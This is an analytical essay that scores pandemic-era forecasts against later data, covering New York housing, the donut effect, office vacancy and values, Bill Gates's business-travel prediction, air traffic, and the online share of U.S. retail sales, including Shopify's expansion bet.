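Rents did fall in 2020, by more than 10 percent in the densest and most central areas of the largest U.S. cities, according to *The donut effect*, an early brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Altucher expected falling prices to lead to further declines. But the New York City Comptroller's *NYC's Post-Pandemic Rebound* (2025) describes escalating apartment rents and historically low vacancy. Home prices in the metropolitan area rose by more than 60 percent between April 2020 and April 2025, while overall prices rose by 25 percent. Rents have also recovered in other cities where forecasters had expected lasting decline. In late 2025 GlobeSt (2025) reported that rents had risen by more than 5 percent in a year in San Francisco, Chicago and Detroit, where developers had built few new apartments.

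Rents are high even though the city has 220,000 fewer people than in 2020, partly because the average household has become smaller, so the same number of people need more apartments. Housing was also short before the pandemic. Between 2010 and 2024 the number of jobs in the city rose by 28 percent and the number of homes by 11 percent. The comptroller's economists conclude that a lack of homes, rather than a lack of demand, is now holding the city back. If so, population understates how far demand has recovered. Altucher's forecast was most clearly wrong about the city's housing market.

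The evidence on jobs is more mixed. Private employment in New York fell by 23 percent in spring 2020, compared with 16 percent nationally. Altucher wrote that there would be no business opportunities "for years," but total employment had returned to its pre-pandemic peak by 2023. Tourism, the hardest-hit industry, has also fully recovered, which counts against his forecast for theaters and museums.

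The recovery looks weaker when compared with the pre-pandemic trend. City employment grew by nearly 2.5 percent a year in the decade before the pandemic, and it is still well below where that growth would have taken it. Almost all the net gain since 2019 came in health care and social assistance. Job growth in finance, information and professional services, the industries that made Manhattan expensive, had essentially stalled by mid-2025. A forecast of no change from 2019 would have been close on the number of jobs but would have missed the shift toward health care and social assistance.

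### The donut effect

Forecasters who looked at moves within metropolitan areas did best at predicting where people would live. Ramani and Bloom (2021), in *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities*, argued that demand was moving from city centers to the surrounding suburbs. They combined Zillow's rent and home-value indexes with change-of-address requests from the U.S. Postal Service. They then compared city centers, defined as zip codes whose midpoints lie within two kilometers of the central business district, with the least densely populated half of zip codes.

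The centers of the 12 largest metropolitan areas lost a net 9 percent of their residents and 16 percent of their businesses, while low-density areas gained 1 to 2 percent. After adjustment for pre-pandemic trends, rents grew about 15 percentage points less in the centers, and home prices more than 20 points less. The effect was smaller in the next 38 metropolitan areas and close to zero in the rest.

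Ramani and Bloom attributed the pattern to hybrid work. Someone who commutes two days a week can accept a longer trip and move from the center to a suburb, but can't move to another state. Altucher's argument depended on fully remote work, and most of the people who left did not move as he expected. *How working from home reshapes cities* (Ramani, Alcedo and Bloom, 2024) later found that about three-fifths of the households that left big-city centers moved to suburbs of the same city. According to SIEPR's *For major US cities, the 'donut effect' persists*, another 29 percent went to smaller cities, 9 percent to another of the 12 largest cities, and 4 percent to rural areas.

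In 2021 the economists said the effect might reverse once the pandemic subsided. It didn't reverse, but it stopped growing. The 12 largest cities have lost 8 percent of their downtown residents, and by 2023 home values in the centers had fallen 40 percentage points behind those in the suburbs.

These losses look much worse than Manhattan's 1.7 percent, partly because the areas differ and partly because change-of-address forms largely miss people who arrive from abroad. The postal data may also exaggerate moves. When Ramani and Bloom compared them with Census Bureau data from before the pandemic, ten more movers in the postal data corresponded to only about three more in the census data, possibly because the post office also records temporary moves.

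Growth has also shifted further out, beyond the older suburbs. The Census Bureau's *Population Gains in Metro Areas Driven Largely by Growth in the Exurbs* compares four metropolitan areas between 2020 and 2025. Dallas grew by 1.9 percent, while Celina, on the outer edge of its metropolitan area, nearly quadrupled in population. New York and Minneapolis showed a milder version of the same pattern. Seattle was the exception, growing by 6.5 percent, faster than many of its suburbs. Forecasters deserve limited credit for predicting this shift, because American suburbs had grown faster than their cities for most of the past few decades. In 2023–24 the central cities of the 56 largest metropolitan areas, taken together, briefly grew faster than their suburbs.

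The pandemic exodus mostly affected a few very large cities. *CRE Missed The Real Danger During The Pandemic*, a 2025 review of the property industry's lockdown forecasts by the news site Bisnow, concludes that the flight from cities was "more anecdote than reality." It uses national home-sales data, in which cities accounted for about 13 percent of sales through 2021, 10 percent in 2022 and 16 percent in 2024. The conclusion is too strong, because home sales leave out renters, who make up most households in New York, and national averages hide the losses in the largest cities.

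### Empty offices

Altucher was closest to right about offices, the first step in his argument. Estimates of U.S. office vacancy vary because each property firm counts a different set of buildings. Moody's put vacancy at a record 21 percent in the first quarter of 2026, Bisnow reported. *Why empty offices affect more than landlords* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a second-quarter rate of 18.3 percent from CBRE, a real-estate firm, after the largest quarterly fall since 2015. *What's Next for the U.S. Office Market?* (Auchincloss, 2026) cites a rate of about 18 percent from CoStar, a property data company, also down from a year earlier. CoStar's count of new leases was still about 9 percent below the 2015–2019 average.

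The most recent reports are more positive. Building Design+Construction's *Office demand is rebounding toward pre-pandemic peaks* (2026) cites an October analysis by the property firm JLL, which found rents for the best buildings rising steeply as supply tightened. Davis (2026), in *Stabilizing Footprints, Demand Shifts Drive U.S. Office Leasing in Q3*, reports that developers are building fewer offices, which should help bring vacancy down further. But the recovery is uneven. CBRE put the vacancy rate for top-quality buildings at only 12.3 percent, six percentage points below its rate for the whole market.

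*Work from Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse* (Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) provides the main academic estimate of how much value offices lost. Because an office building's value depends on its future rent, the economists used data on individual leases from more than 100 U.S. markets to estimate how much rent landlords would lose. Annual lease revenue fell by more than 15 percent between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, according to a Columbia Business School review of the research. Many tenants were still in multi-year leases and had not yet had a chance to give up space, so the economists used a model to estimate the losses still to come. They estimated that the long-run value of offices fell by 46 percent in New York and by $556.8 billion across all U.S. markets.

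The first version of the estimate, in 2022, had New York offices losing 28 percent of their value by 2029. In May 2023 the economists raised this to 44 percent, according to Fortune (2023). The 46 percent figure comes from a model rather than an average of sale prices, and it can't be properly checked until more of the old leases expire.

The same research made the "urban doom loop" famous. In this loop, falling office values reduce a city's property-tax revenue, the city has to cut services or raise taxes, downtown becomes less attractive, and office values fall again. The argument resembles Altucher's second loop, with more careful evidence for the first step. That step has happened, and Nicholas Bloom, Ramani's co-author, says the shift to the suburbs has put large cities under serious fiscal stress. But the loop also requires people and businesses to keep leaving, and after 2022 big cities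 were growing again.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, one of the economists, told Columbia Business School, where he teaches, that the market was "a slow-moving train wreck," as he had predicted. He still considers the doom loop a risk for cities that rely heavily on commercial property taxes, but he doesn't expect the end of cities. According to his university's article, the paper's central predictions have "largely played out," which is fair for office values but not for the doom loop.

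Remote work and higher interest rates both hurt offices. Bisnow's review found that the property industry had expected the pandemic to wreck the market and had overlooked inflation. The word "inflation" did not appear in a Bisnow headline between June 2018 and January 2021. In 2021 cheap borrowing gave the industry a record year, with $1.3 trillion of sales worldwide. Then inflation rose, central banks raised interest rates, and global sales fell by 37 percent in 2023. Many owners who had borrowed to buy were paying more in interest than they received in rent.

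By the end of 2024, about $102 billion of U.S. commercial property was in financial distress, four times as much as at the end of 2019, and offices made up about half. Investors who had waited for bargains mostly stayed away, unsure how people would use offices. Altucher had predicted this standoff for the whole city, and it happened in offices, the one market where demand had really fallen. Higher interest rates make it hard to say how much of the fall in office prices came from remote work.

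### Did everyone get cities wrong?

In *Everyone Got Cities Wrong*, a 2025 essay for the magazine Vital City, Florida calls the forecasts of urban doom "completely wrong." His main evidence is that 68 of the 72 largest U.S. cities gained population in the year to mid-2024. He adds that startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised nearly $100 billion in 2024, more than 45 percent of all U.S. venture capital, while funding in Miami fell from $7.1 billion in 2022 to $2.7 billion. Austin, which Altucher had recommended as the "next Silicon Valley," gets less than 2 percent of U.S. venture capital.

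Florida is right that New York was not dead. He wrote that the city grew by about 85,000 people in the year to July 2024, a figure the Census Bureau has since revised to 163,000. But growth peaked that year, and a year later a third of the big cities were shrinking. Most of the growth he cited had depended on immigration, which he did not mention. The Bay Area's success also owes a lot to the AI boom, which no one in the 2020 debate had predicted.

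Florida's verdict is too broad for offices and city centers. He concedes that many downtowns will never recover from high office vacancies and that families with children are still leaving for the suburbs, but he says these problems fall short of an "irrevocable downward spiral." Almost any city would look healthy by that standard. A 2020 prediction that big cities would keep most of their people, lose a tenth of their downtown residents and need much less office space would have been nearly right on all three points, and Sachs came fairly close to making it.

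Nor did everyone get cities wrong. Sachs and Seinfeld both expected New York to recover, and so did Florida.

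## Air and business travel

At a conference in November 2020, Bill Gates predicted that "over 50%" of business travel would go away. That forecast has been much less accurate than the one he made in the same sentence about office days, which overestimated their fall by about half.

### Gates's reasoning and the reply

Gates thought companies would set "a very high threshold for actually doing that business trip," Business Travel News Europe reported. He seems to have generalized from his own year. He used to fly to New York regularly for round tables with drug companies, but in 2020 he did all five by video. He had not taken a business trip since early March and was "kind of embarrassed" to find that he liked parts of the new routine, because travel had disrupted his reading and sleep. He conceded that meeting in person, as his interviewer had flown in to do, was "the gold standard," and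 that he had made no new business friends since the pandemic began, because video software had no equivalent of running into someone after a meeting.

He gave no date, but he presented the change as permanent, so any year after the emergency is a fair test.

*In a post-pandemic world, what happens to business travel?* (2021), a short article by the British forecasting firm Oxford Economics, argued the opposite two months later. The firm argued that people misunderstand each other less in person, and that visits help them work across languages and cultures and keep clients for longer. It added that business travel took longer to recover than leisure travel after the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, but regained its old peak both times. It also cited a mid-2020 survey for SAP Concur, which sells travel and expense software, in which 92 percent of business travelers expected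 the restrictions to hurt their employers, for example through fewer signed deals.

The survey is the weakest piece of evidence, because a company can lose business when nobody travels at all and still manage well with half as many trips. The history is better evidence, but Altucher's point about faster internet applies here too. Companies had no cheap substitute for travel in either earlier crisis, so the history couldn't show whether travel would return once they had one.

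Unlike Gates, Oxford Economics gave dates, expecting domestic business travel to regain its pre-pandemic level by 2023 and international business spending to do so by 2024. In October 2020, Bank of America's researchers also expected no rebound in corporate travel until "late 2023 or in 2024," according to the World Economic Forum. In early 2021, the travel news site Skift imagined a 2025 in which work trips rivaled the 2019 record because companies had to fly in remote staff to meet each other.

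### Money, inflation and trips

The most widely quoted figures come from the Global Business Travel Association (GBTA), the industry's trade body, which estimates spending in 72 countries. GBTA's *Business Travel Index Outlook* (2025) puts world spending at $1.43 trillion in 2019 and $661 billion in 2020, a fall of 54 percent, so Gates's number was about right for that year. Chipkin (2026), in *GBTA Report Forecasts $1.71 Trillion in Business Travel Spending This Year*, reports that spending passed its 2019 level in 2024 and reached $1.59 trillion in 2025, and that GBTA forecasts $1.71 trillion for 2026. Before adjusting for inflation, spending in 2025 was 11 percent above 2019, whereas Gates had predicted a fall.

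But prices have risen a lot since 2019. In its 2025 report GBTA expected that year's spending to be 14 percent, or $134 billion, below 2019 after inflation. The $134 billion is probably in year-2000 dollars. In those dollars 2019 spending was $963 billion, according to Business Travel News' *GBTA Projects Full Corp Travel Spending Recovery for 2024*, and 14 percent of that is about $134 billion. In 2019 dollars the gap would be $200 billion, which is 14 percent of $1.43 trillion.

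Actual business travel spending in 2025 was slightly above GBTA's estimate, partly because of exchange rates, so the inflation-adjusted gap with 2019 is probably nearer 12 or 13 percent. As a rough check, U.S. consumer prices rose 26 percent between 2019 and 2025, so the $1.43 trillion spent in 2019 equals $1.80 trillion in 2025 dollars. The $1.59 trillion spent in 2025 is 12 percent less than that.

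But Gates was presumably thinking of trips rather than dollars. GBTA (2026) estimates that there were 1.82 billion business trips in 2025 and expects 1.3 percent more in 2026. Spending is expected to rise by 7.2 percent, so most of the growth in spending comes from each trip costing more. This is GBTA's first estimate of trip numbers, so the comparison with 2019 has to come from national figures.

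Americans took 441 million domestic business trips in 2025, 95 percent of the 464 million in 2019, according to the U.S. Travel Association's *Travel Forecast* (2026). Trips had fallen to 39 percent of the 2019 level in 2020 and recovered to 80 percent by 2022. Spending on these trips in 2025, adjusted for travel prices, was still 12 percent below 2019. These figures are some of the best evidence against Gates's prediction, but they are estimates, not official counts. The association, a lobby group, produces them with Tourism Economics, which is part of Oxford Economics and a sister company of the firm that disagreed with Gates.

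British figures, which draw on an official passenger survey, fit his prediction better. The New Economics Foundation's *Demand for business flights falls almost a third* (2024) reports that the UK had 29 percent fewer business flights in 2023 than in 2019, or 3.9 million fewer trips, although the economy had grown by 1.8 percent. The foundation is a campaigning think tank that disputes the economic case for bigger airports, but it used data from the Office for National Statistics. VisitBritain's *Understanding Business Visits to Great Britain* (2026) reports that foreigners made 22 percent fewer business visits to Britain in 2024 than in 2019, but spent 1 percent more before adjusting for inflation.

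| Business travel compared with 2019 | Cash spending | Spending after inflation | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | +11% | −12 to −14% | – |
| U.S. domestic, 2025 | +6% | −12% | −5% |
| UK business flights, 2023 | – | −22% | −29% |
| Visits to Britain, 2024 | +1% | −19% | −22% |
| Spending by UK organizations, 2024 | −3% | about −20% | – |

The last row comes from *UK firms failing to optimise business travel spend*, in Business Travel News Europe, which gives totals of £41.5 billion for 2019 and £40.3 billion for 2024. GBTA put the gap at £9 billion after adjusting for inflation.

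The figure for visits to Britain may be too pessimistic. The Office for National Statistics changed its survey in July 2024 and does not endorse comparisons with earlier years. VisitBritain, the national tourism agency, notes that the survey shows visits falling in late 2024, while several other sources suggest moderate growth. The survey also recorded notably fewer truck drivers, who count as business visitors and made up 14 percent of the total that year.

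Gates's forecast was wrong in every row. He expected more than half of business travel to disappear, but global spending on it was down only about an eighth after inflation, and US trips were down a twentieth. His forecast beat one of "no change" only for British flights, where he missed by 21 points and "no change" missed by 29.

The forecast is slightly closer when measured against the pre-pandemic trend. If U.S. business trips would otherwise have grown by 5 percent since 2019, as leisure trips did, the shortfall is about 10 percent instead of 5. But for half of U.S. business trips to be missing in 2025, they would have had to be on course to grow by about 11 percent a year, which is not plausible.

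Oxford Economics was much closer, though too optimistic about the timing. World business travel spending passed its 2019 level in 2024 before adjusting for inflation, but GBTA did not expect a full recovery in real terms until 2029. U.S. domestic business trips were at 89 percent of their 2019 level in 2023, the year Oxford Economics had named for a recovery. Its sister company now expects those trips to return to their 2019 level in 2027 or 2028. It expects real spending on them to remain 3 percent below the 2019 level in 2030.

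### Which trips disappeared

Gates had in mind people who fly to meetings, but most business travel is of other kinds. In 2025 Americans made 441 million business trips and 199 million domestic air trips for all purposes. Even if every air trip had been for business, 55 percent of business trips would have been by road. Manufacturers and utilities account for 42 percent of the world's business-travel spending, according to Chipkin, and an engineer can't repair a turbine by video.

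The forecast was closest for large companies like Microsoft. Murray's *Study*, an article for the news site BusinessGreen, reported an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment, which found that at one stage of the recovery nearly half of the world's largest companies were flying less than half as much as before the pandemic. Many of these companies had adopted green travel policies, which may have reduced their flying as much as video calls did. The gap between large companies and others is probably closing. In Deloitte's *Corporate business travel survey* (2026), the bigger companies expected the fastest growth, and more than half of them projected at least 6 percent more trips.

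Some evidence supports the higher threshold that Gates described. Suzanne Neufang, GBTA's chief executive, told its 2026 convention that companies had not stepped away from travel but were "increasingly more selective." In Britain, visits for conferences, trade shows and other large events, the meetings that are hardest to replace, were 1 percent above their 2019 level in 2024, while business visits as a whole were 22 percent below.

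This also fits Skift's idea that people would travel to gather in groups, but the American figures do not. Adjusted for inflation, U.S. spending in 2025 was 85 percent of its 2019 level for group business travel and 89 percent for individual business trips. Skift was nearly right about the number of U.S. trips, but there is little sign that company get-togethers were the reason.

### Airlines

Air travel was strong in 2025 despite weak business travel, because business travelers are not the airlines' main customers. UK airports handled a record 302 million passengers, 2 percent more than the year before, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *UK aviation officially breaks records with over 300m passenger journeys in 2025*. U.S. domestic air trips were 5 percent above 2019.

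Forecasts of total air traffic were among the better predictions made in 2020. In May, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents the world's airlines, expected traffic, measured as the number of paying passengers multiplied by the distance they fly, to pass its 2019 level in 2023. In July it moved the date to 2024, partly because companies appeared to be replacing trips with video calls. World traffic was still about 6 percent below its 2019 level in 2023 and nearly 4 percent above it in 2024, so the July forecast was right about the year.

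The recovery is weaker when compared with the pre-pandemic trend. Air traffic grew by about 4 percent in 2019, and five more years at that rate would have made it more than 20 percent higher by 2024. Traffic did return to its 2019 level, but most of that further growth didn't happen.

Warren Buffett was more pessimistic than IATA. In May 2020 he told shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway, his investment company, that the company had sold all its shares in the four largest U.S. airlines. He said he did not know whether people would fly as much in three or four years as they had in 2019. If only 70 or 80 percent of the business came back, he said, the airlines would have too many planes. He thought the industry had changed in a major way but said he hoped he was wrong.

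He was wrong about the passengers, at least in the U.S., where domestic air trips were at 92 percent of their 2019 level in 2022 and 101 percent in 2023, three years after he spoke. But he had expressed a doubt rather than a forecast, and he gave no probability, so there is little to score. The return of passengers also doesn't settle whether he should have kept the shares, because airlines borrowed heavily to survive 2020 and full planes don't guarantee that shareholders make money.

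### Why leisure travel came back first

Most of the passengers who filled those planes were on vacation or visiting family. U.S. leisure trips fell only to 76 percent of their 2019 level in 2020, passed that level in 2022 and were 5 percent above it in 2025. British residents made 94.6 million visits abroad in 2024 (Office for National Statistics, 2025), compared with the previous record of 93.1 million in 2019 (The Independent, 2025). The change of survey method affects these figures too and makes the new record less certain, but visits had clearly recovered.

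The most obvious reason business travel recovered less than leisure travel is that a video call can replace a meeting but not a vacation. City AM's *Demand for UK business flights has fallen by nearly a third* (2024) attributes the drop in British business flights to home working and video calls. Also, a family that missed its vacation in 2020 still wanted one in 2022, but a sales team that had closed a deal by video had no reason to fly out later.

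Video calls can't be the whole explanation, because business travel also lagged behind leisure after 2001 and 2008, when hardly anyone used them. Employers cut travel budgets in a downturn and restore them slowly. High prices now also seem to be holding business travel back. U.S. hotel prices rose 21 percent between 2019 and 2025, and among people whose travel had decreased, about twice as many blamed airfares or hotel rates in Deloitte's 2026 survey as the year before. But after inflation, spending on business travel has still not regained its old peak after six years, whereas Oxford Economics had found that after the earlier shocks business travel took about as long as leisure to regain its peak. Video calls are the most likely cause of the remaining gap, though the climate policies of large companies may account for part of it.

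Some people also expected leisure travel to change for good. In June 2020, Brian Chesky, the head of the home-rental company Airbnb, told CNBC that travel as people had known it was over and would not come back. He expected people to drive to small places near home instead of flying to famous cities. Car travel did recover faster at first. In 2021, U.S. car trips were back to 88 percent of their 2019 level, and air trips to only 74 percent. By 2025, air trips had reached 105 percent and car trips 103 percent. The shift from planes to cars was therefore temporary, though these figures don't show whether people chose small towns over famous cities.

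Foreign travel to the United States is the exception to the leisure recovery, and the pandemic is not the main reason. Canadians made 20.7 million visits in 2019 and 20.2 million in 2024, almost a full recovery. In 2025, during a trade dispute between the two governments, they made 16 million. That is nearly a quarter fewer than in 2019, and someone who compared only those two years could easily blame the pandemic for the drop.

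## Online shopping and physical stores

The online share of retail sales had been rising for twenty years, so it was easy to predict in 2020 that more people would shop online. Consultants, journalists and executives made the bolder claim that the pandemic had produced years of growth in a few months, and some companies hired as if the gain would last. This claim is easier to check than most because the U.S. Census Bureau has published the online share of retail sales for every quarter since late 1999.

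### Ten years in three months

The most repeated version came from McKinsey's *The quickening*, a 2020 interactive briefing that charted the online share of U.S. retail sales since 2009 under the title "10 years' growth in 3 months." The briefing also quoted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on "two years' worth of digital transformation in two months." Nobody can check Nadella's claim, because he didn't say what he was measuring.

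McKinsey's "ten years" appears to be the number of earlier years it had taken the online share to rise as much as it did early in the pandemic. The analysts drew on Bank of America, Forrester Analytics, ShawSpring Research and the U.S. Commerce Department. MFour's *eCommerce in 2020* (2021), an infographic from a market-research firm that credits three of those four sources, puts the share at 9.7 percent in 2014, 16 percent in 2019 and 27 percent in 2020. The share grew by 6.3 points in five years and then by 11 points in a few months. At the earlier pace, 11 points would have taken almost nine years, which is close to McKinsey's ten.

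The official Census share is much lower. It averaged 10.6 percent in 2019 and peaked at 16.3 percent in the second quarter of 2020. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, since leaving out car dealers and gas stations, which sell little online, raises the share. But a narrower definition can't easily explain why the infographic's share rose by 69 percent and the official one by 54 percent. The 27 percent probably describes a few weeks when most shops were shut rather than a whole quarter. McKinsey's chart also ended with a point labeled "Q1 2020," although lockdowns began only in late March and the official share for that quarter was 11.9 percent, up 0.7 points.

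The claim of ten years' growth in three months changed as people repeated it. According to Media Confidential (2020), a blog summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, McKinsey had concluded that the shift "otherwise would have taken 10 years." That is a different claim, about the future, because a rise that took ten years in the past can take far fewer in the future if growth is speeding up. MFour changed the three months to six, and YouGov, the polling company, repeated "ten years of growth in only 90 days" as fact.

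Other 2020 estimates of the shift were smaller. Axios' *A quantum leap for e-commerce* (2020) used the first Census figures to show that e-commerce's share of retail sales had grown as much in three months as in the previous five years, but added that it was unclear whether shoppers would return to stores. An IBM index, described in the World Economic Forum's *COVID-19 pandemic accelerated shift to e-commerce by 5 years, new report says* (2020), also put the acceleration at about five years.

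McKinsey's own later estimate, in *Digital fast-forward*, was even lower, at a global gain of three years. It was based on the average share of companies' dealings with customers that were digital, which rose from 20 percent in June 2017 to 36 percent in December 2019 and 58 percent in July 2020. The 22-point gain in 2020 equaled about three and a half years of growth at the earlier average of 6.4 points a year. But the share was still 20 percent in May 2018, and at the pace of the 19 months after that, the 2020 gain equaled only about two years of growth.

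McKinsey also compared countries using data from Euromonitor, a market-research company. In that data, the U.S. online share rose by 4.6 points between 2019 and 2020, after rising by an average of 1.4 points a year since 2015. That is a little over three years of growth at the earlier rate.

### The rise, the fall and the second rise

The U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of about 10,800 retail firms each month how much they sold online. The bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) classifies a sale as online if the customer places the order online, so groceries that someone orders on a phone and collects from the store's parking lot are included. The figures leave out restaurants, travel bookings, ticket agencies and firms with no paid employees. The margin of error for the online share of retail sales is about half a percentage point either way.

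The St. Louis Fed's FRED series *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) shows that online shopping's share of U.S. retail sales rose from 4.2 percent at the start of 2010 to 11.2 percent at the end of 2019, then jumped to 16.3 percent in the second quarter of 2020. It fell to 14.9 percent in the next quarter and drifted down to 14.2 percent by the second quarter of 2022. The share then rose again, matching its 2020 peak in the second quarter of 2025. It reached 17.1 percent a year later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (August 2026).

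The lasting share, the part of the 2020 jump that remained, was therefore 59 percent in mid-2022, 100 percent in mid-2025 and 116 percent in mid-2026. The last two figures have the same flaw as the invented shop's orders, because online shopping's share of sales would have kept rising without a pandemic, so they don't prove that the people who said shopping had changed forever were right.

### Fitting a trend

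To estimate the pre-pandemic trend, one can number the 40 quarters from 2010 to 2019 from 0 to 39 and find the line that passes closest to all 40 values, in the sense of making the squared gaps as small as possible. The result is

share = 3.78 + 0.1704 × quarter number

or about 0.68 points a year. The second quarter of 2026 is number 65, so the line gives 14.9 percent for it.

A straight line isn't the only reasonable choice. The share grew by about 0.4 points in 2011 and by 0.9 points in 2019, while its percentage growth stayed near 10 percent a year. Fitting a constant growth rate instead gives

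share = 4.25 × 1.0246^(quarter number)

which comes to 20.6 percent for the same quarter. A compromise is to fit a straight line to 2016–2019 only, when the share was rising by about 0.89 points a year.

| Online share of U.S. retail sales | Q2 2020 | 2022 average | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 16.3% | 14.4% | 17.1% |
| Straight line, 2010–2019 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Straight line, 2016–2019 | 11.3% | 13.2% | 16.7% |
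| Constant growth rate, 2010–2019 | 11.5% | 14.2% | 20.6% |

Whether the pandemic had a lasting effect on online shopping depends on the trend used for comparison. Compared with the straight line for the whole decade, the pandemic raised online shopping by about two points, and the gain has lasted. Against the line for 2016–2019, the gain in 2026 is 0.4 points, within the margin of error. Against the constant growth rate, online shopping was back on trend in 2022 and is now 3.5 points below it.

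The constant growth rate fits the 2010s best. The ten-year straight line was already 0.8 points too low by the end of 2019. But the share can't keep growing by 10 percent a year, because Americans would then buy everything online by 2042. Since 2022 it has risen by about 0.7 points a year, less than in the years just before the pandemic. Growth had to slow eventually, and no one can tell from these figures whether it slowed because of the pandemic or would have done so anyway.

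The trends give more similar results for the claim that shopping "jumped ahead" by years. Each trend gives a date when the share would have reached its actual level without a pandemic, and the jump is the number of years between that date and the real one.

| Years ahead of trend | Q2 2020 | 2022 average | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 2010–2019 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Straight line, 2016–2019 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
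| Constant growth rate, 2010–2019 | 3.6 | 0.2 | −1.9 |

Even at its peak, online shopping was less than ten years ahead of its pre-pandemic trend, however that trend is calculated. IBM's estimate of five years was fair for the spring of 2020, but by 2022 the lead was three years at most. Predictions that a leap of five or ten years would be permanent were wrong.

### The revised figures

*Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an online share of 17.9 percent for the latest quarter. Nearly all of the increase from the 17.1 percent previously reported for the second quarter comes from the Census Bureau's revision of its retail figures, which used historical corrections and newer annual surveys (U.S. Census Bureau, *Monthly Retail Trade*). Online sales rose by 1.6 percent between the two quarters and all retail sales by 1.1 percent, so the revised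 second-quarter share must be about 17.8 percent.

Figures from the old and new editions therefore aren't comparable. FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026) puts online sales 1.6 percent lower at the end of 2019 and 1.5 percent higher at the end of 2024 than the older figures in YCharts' *US E-Commerce Sales* (2026). The calculations above use only the older edition. The revision adds about 0.7 percentage points to recent shares, which would make the lasting gain look somewhat larger but would still leave the 2026 share nearly three points below where constant growth would have put it.

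In the revised dollar figures, online sales grew by 14.8 percent a year from the start of 2010 to the end of 2019, and by 13.5 percent a year from then until the third quarter of 2026. This rough comparison shows no sign of a permanent acceleration, even though the second period includes both the 2020 jump and much higher inflation.

### What happened to stores

Forecasters who expected a leap in online shopping usually also expected trouble for physical stores. IBM predicted that department-store sales would fall by more than 60 percent in 2020 and that online sales would grow by nearly 20 percent. Online sales grew by 41 percent. Department stores had a terrible year, but their sales fell by far less than 60 percent. Across all of retail, offline sales were about a tenth lower in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier.

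Offline sales, calculated by subtracting online sales from total retail sales, rose 33 percent, from about $1.19 trillion in the last quarter of 2019 to $1.58 trillion in the last quarter of 2025. Consumer prices rose 26 percent over roughly the same period. After inflation, offline sales grew around 5 percent, while online sales grew by more than two-thirds. Nearly all offline spending goes to physical shops, including car dealers and gas stations. These totals don't show how many shops closed, since a chain can sell more from fewer stores, and clothing stores in malls can close even when car dealers do well.

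Stores also still account for most of the growth in US retail sales, about two-thirds in the year to the third quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports that online sales rose by 10.4 percent over that year, against 5.6 percent for retail as a whole.

Michael Dyer, a UCLA computer scientist, predicted that online shoppers would outnumber store shoppers by 2025. He was almost certainly wrong, because about 83 percent of retail spending was still offline that year and most online shoppers also visited stores. The spending figure comes from the Census Bureau and measures dollars rather than people, so it doesn't test his prediction exactly.

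Shoppers were also optimistic that their new habits would last. In a McKinsey survey that Media Confidential describes, more than half of consumers said in 2020 that they would keep using curbside pickup and grocery delivery. Many probably did, at least sometimes, but they could have done so far less often. The survey measured only whether they intended to continue.

### Shopify's bet

Some executives planned for the shift to online shopping to last. Shopify sells software that retailers use to run online stores, and its sales grew 86 percent in 2020 and 57 percent in 2021 (SiliconANGLE, 2022). Tobi Lütke, its founder and chief executive, had to decide whether the surge was "a temporary effect or a new normal," according to a staff memo quoted in *E-Commerce Slips to Pre-Covid Trajectory* (Paulson, 2022). He bet that the online share of retail would "permanently leap ahead by 5 or even 10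 years" and expanded the company to match.

In July 2022, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that the company's bet on a lasting jump in online shopping had failed and cut about 1,000 jobs, 10 percent of the workforce. Most of the cuts were in recruiting, support and sales, BetaKit reported. Lütke wrote that the share of spending that went online was "reverting to roughly where pre-COVID data would have suggested" (Retail TouchPoints, *Shopify Cuts Workforce 10% as Ecommerce Demand Cools*). By then, Shopify's shares had fallen about 83 percent from their high of the previous year.

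Lütke's account fits the Census figures well, though whether the online share had fully reverted depends on the trend used. The share was 14.2 percent in the quarter before his memo, close to the 14.0 percent projected from a constant growth rate but one to two points above the straight-line projections. The permanent five-year leap he had bet on would have put the 2022 share between 15.6 and 23 percent, depending on which of the three trends is used. The actual share was 14.4 percent, so the bet failed on all three.

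He also wrote when the online share of retail sales was at a low point. Online sales in dollars had risen by almost a fifth since the second quarter of 2020, but their share had fallen, mainly because people went back to stores and spent more there. High gasoline prices in mid-2022 probably exaggerated the drop, since fuel counts as retail and hardly anyone buys it online. The share began to rise again that summer, so expecting the 2020–2022 decline to continue would have been the opposite mistake.

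Other companies had made similar bets. In July 2022 Amazon said it would delay or cancel 16 warehouse openings in the United States. In November Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, announced layoffs and wrote that the world had "rotated overnight towards e-commerce" in 2020 and was now shifting again (The Hustle, 2022). A week later Mark Zuckerberg announced the largest layoffs in the history of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Many people had predicted a permanent acceleration, he told employees, and "I did too, so I made the decision to significantly increase our investments" (Fortune, 2022).

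Besides the failed forecast, Meta faced an economic slowdown. It earns most of its money from advertising and had just reported its first two quarterly falls in revenue. A chief executive announcing layoffs may also prefer to blame an error that many others made rather than one that only he made.

### When a losing bet is reasonable

Lütke and Zuckerberg both wrote "I got this wrong," but they described different mistakes. Zuckerberg said he had believed the acceleration would be permanent. According to Fortune, Lütke said he couldn't have known, but "if there was a chance that this was true," Shopify had to grow enough to be ready. He was weighing the consequences of each error. If Shopify stayed small and the leap was real, merchants would go to competitors and might never come back, whereas expanding for a temporary leap would waste money and the company would have to shrink again.

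The reasoning can be made exact. Let p be the probability that the leap is permanent, U the cost of being unprepared for it and O the cost of expanding for nothing. Expanding is the better choice if

p × U > (1 − p) × O, which is the same as p > O ÷ (O + U).

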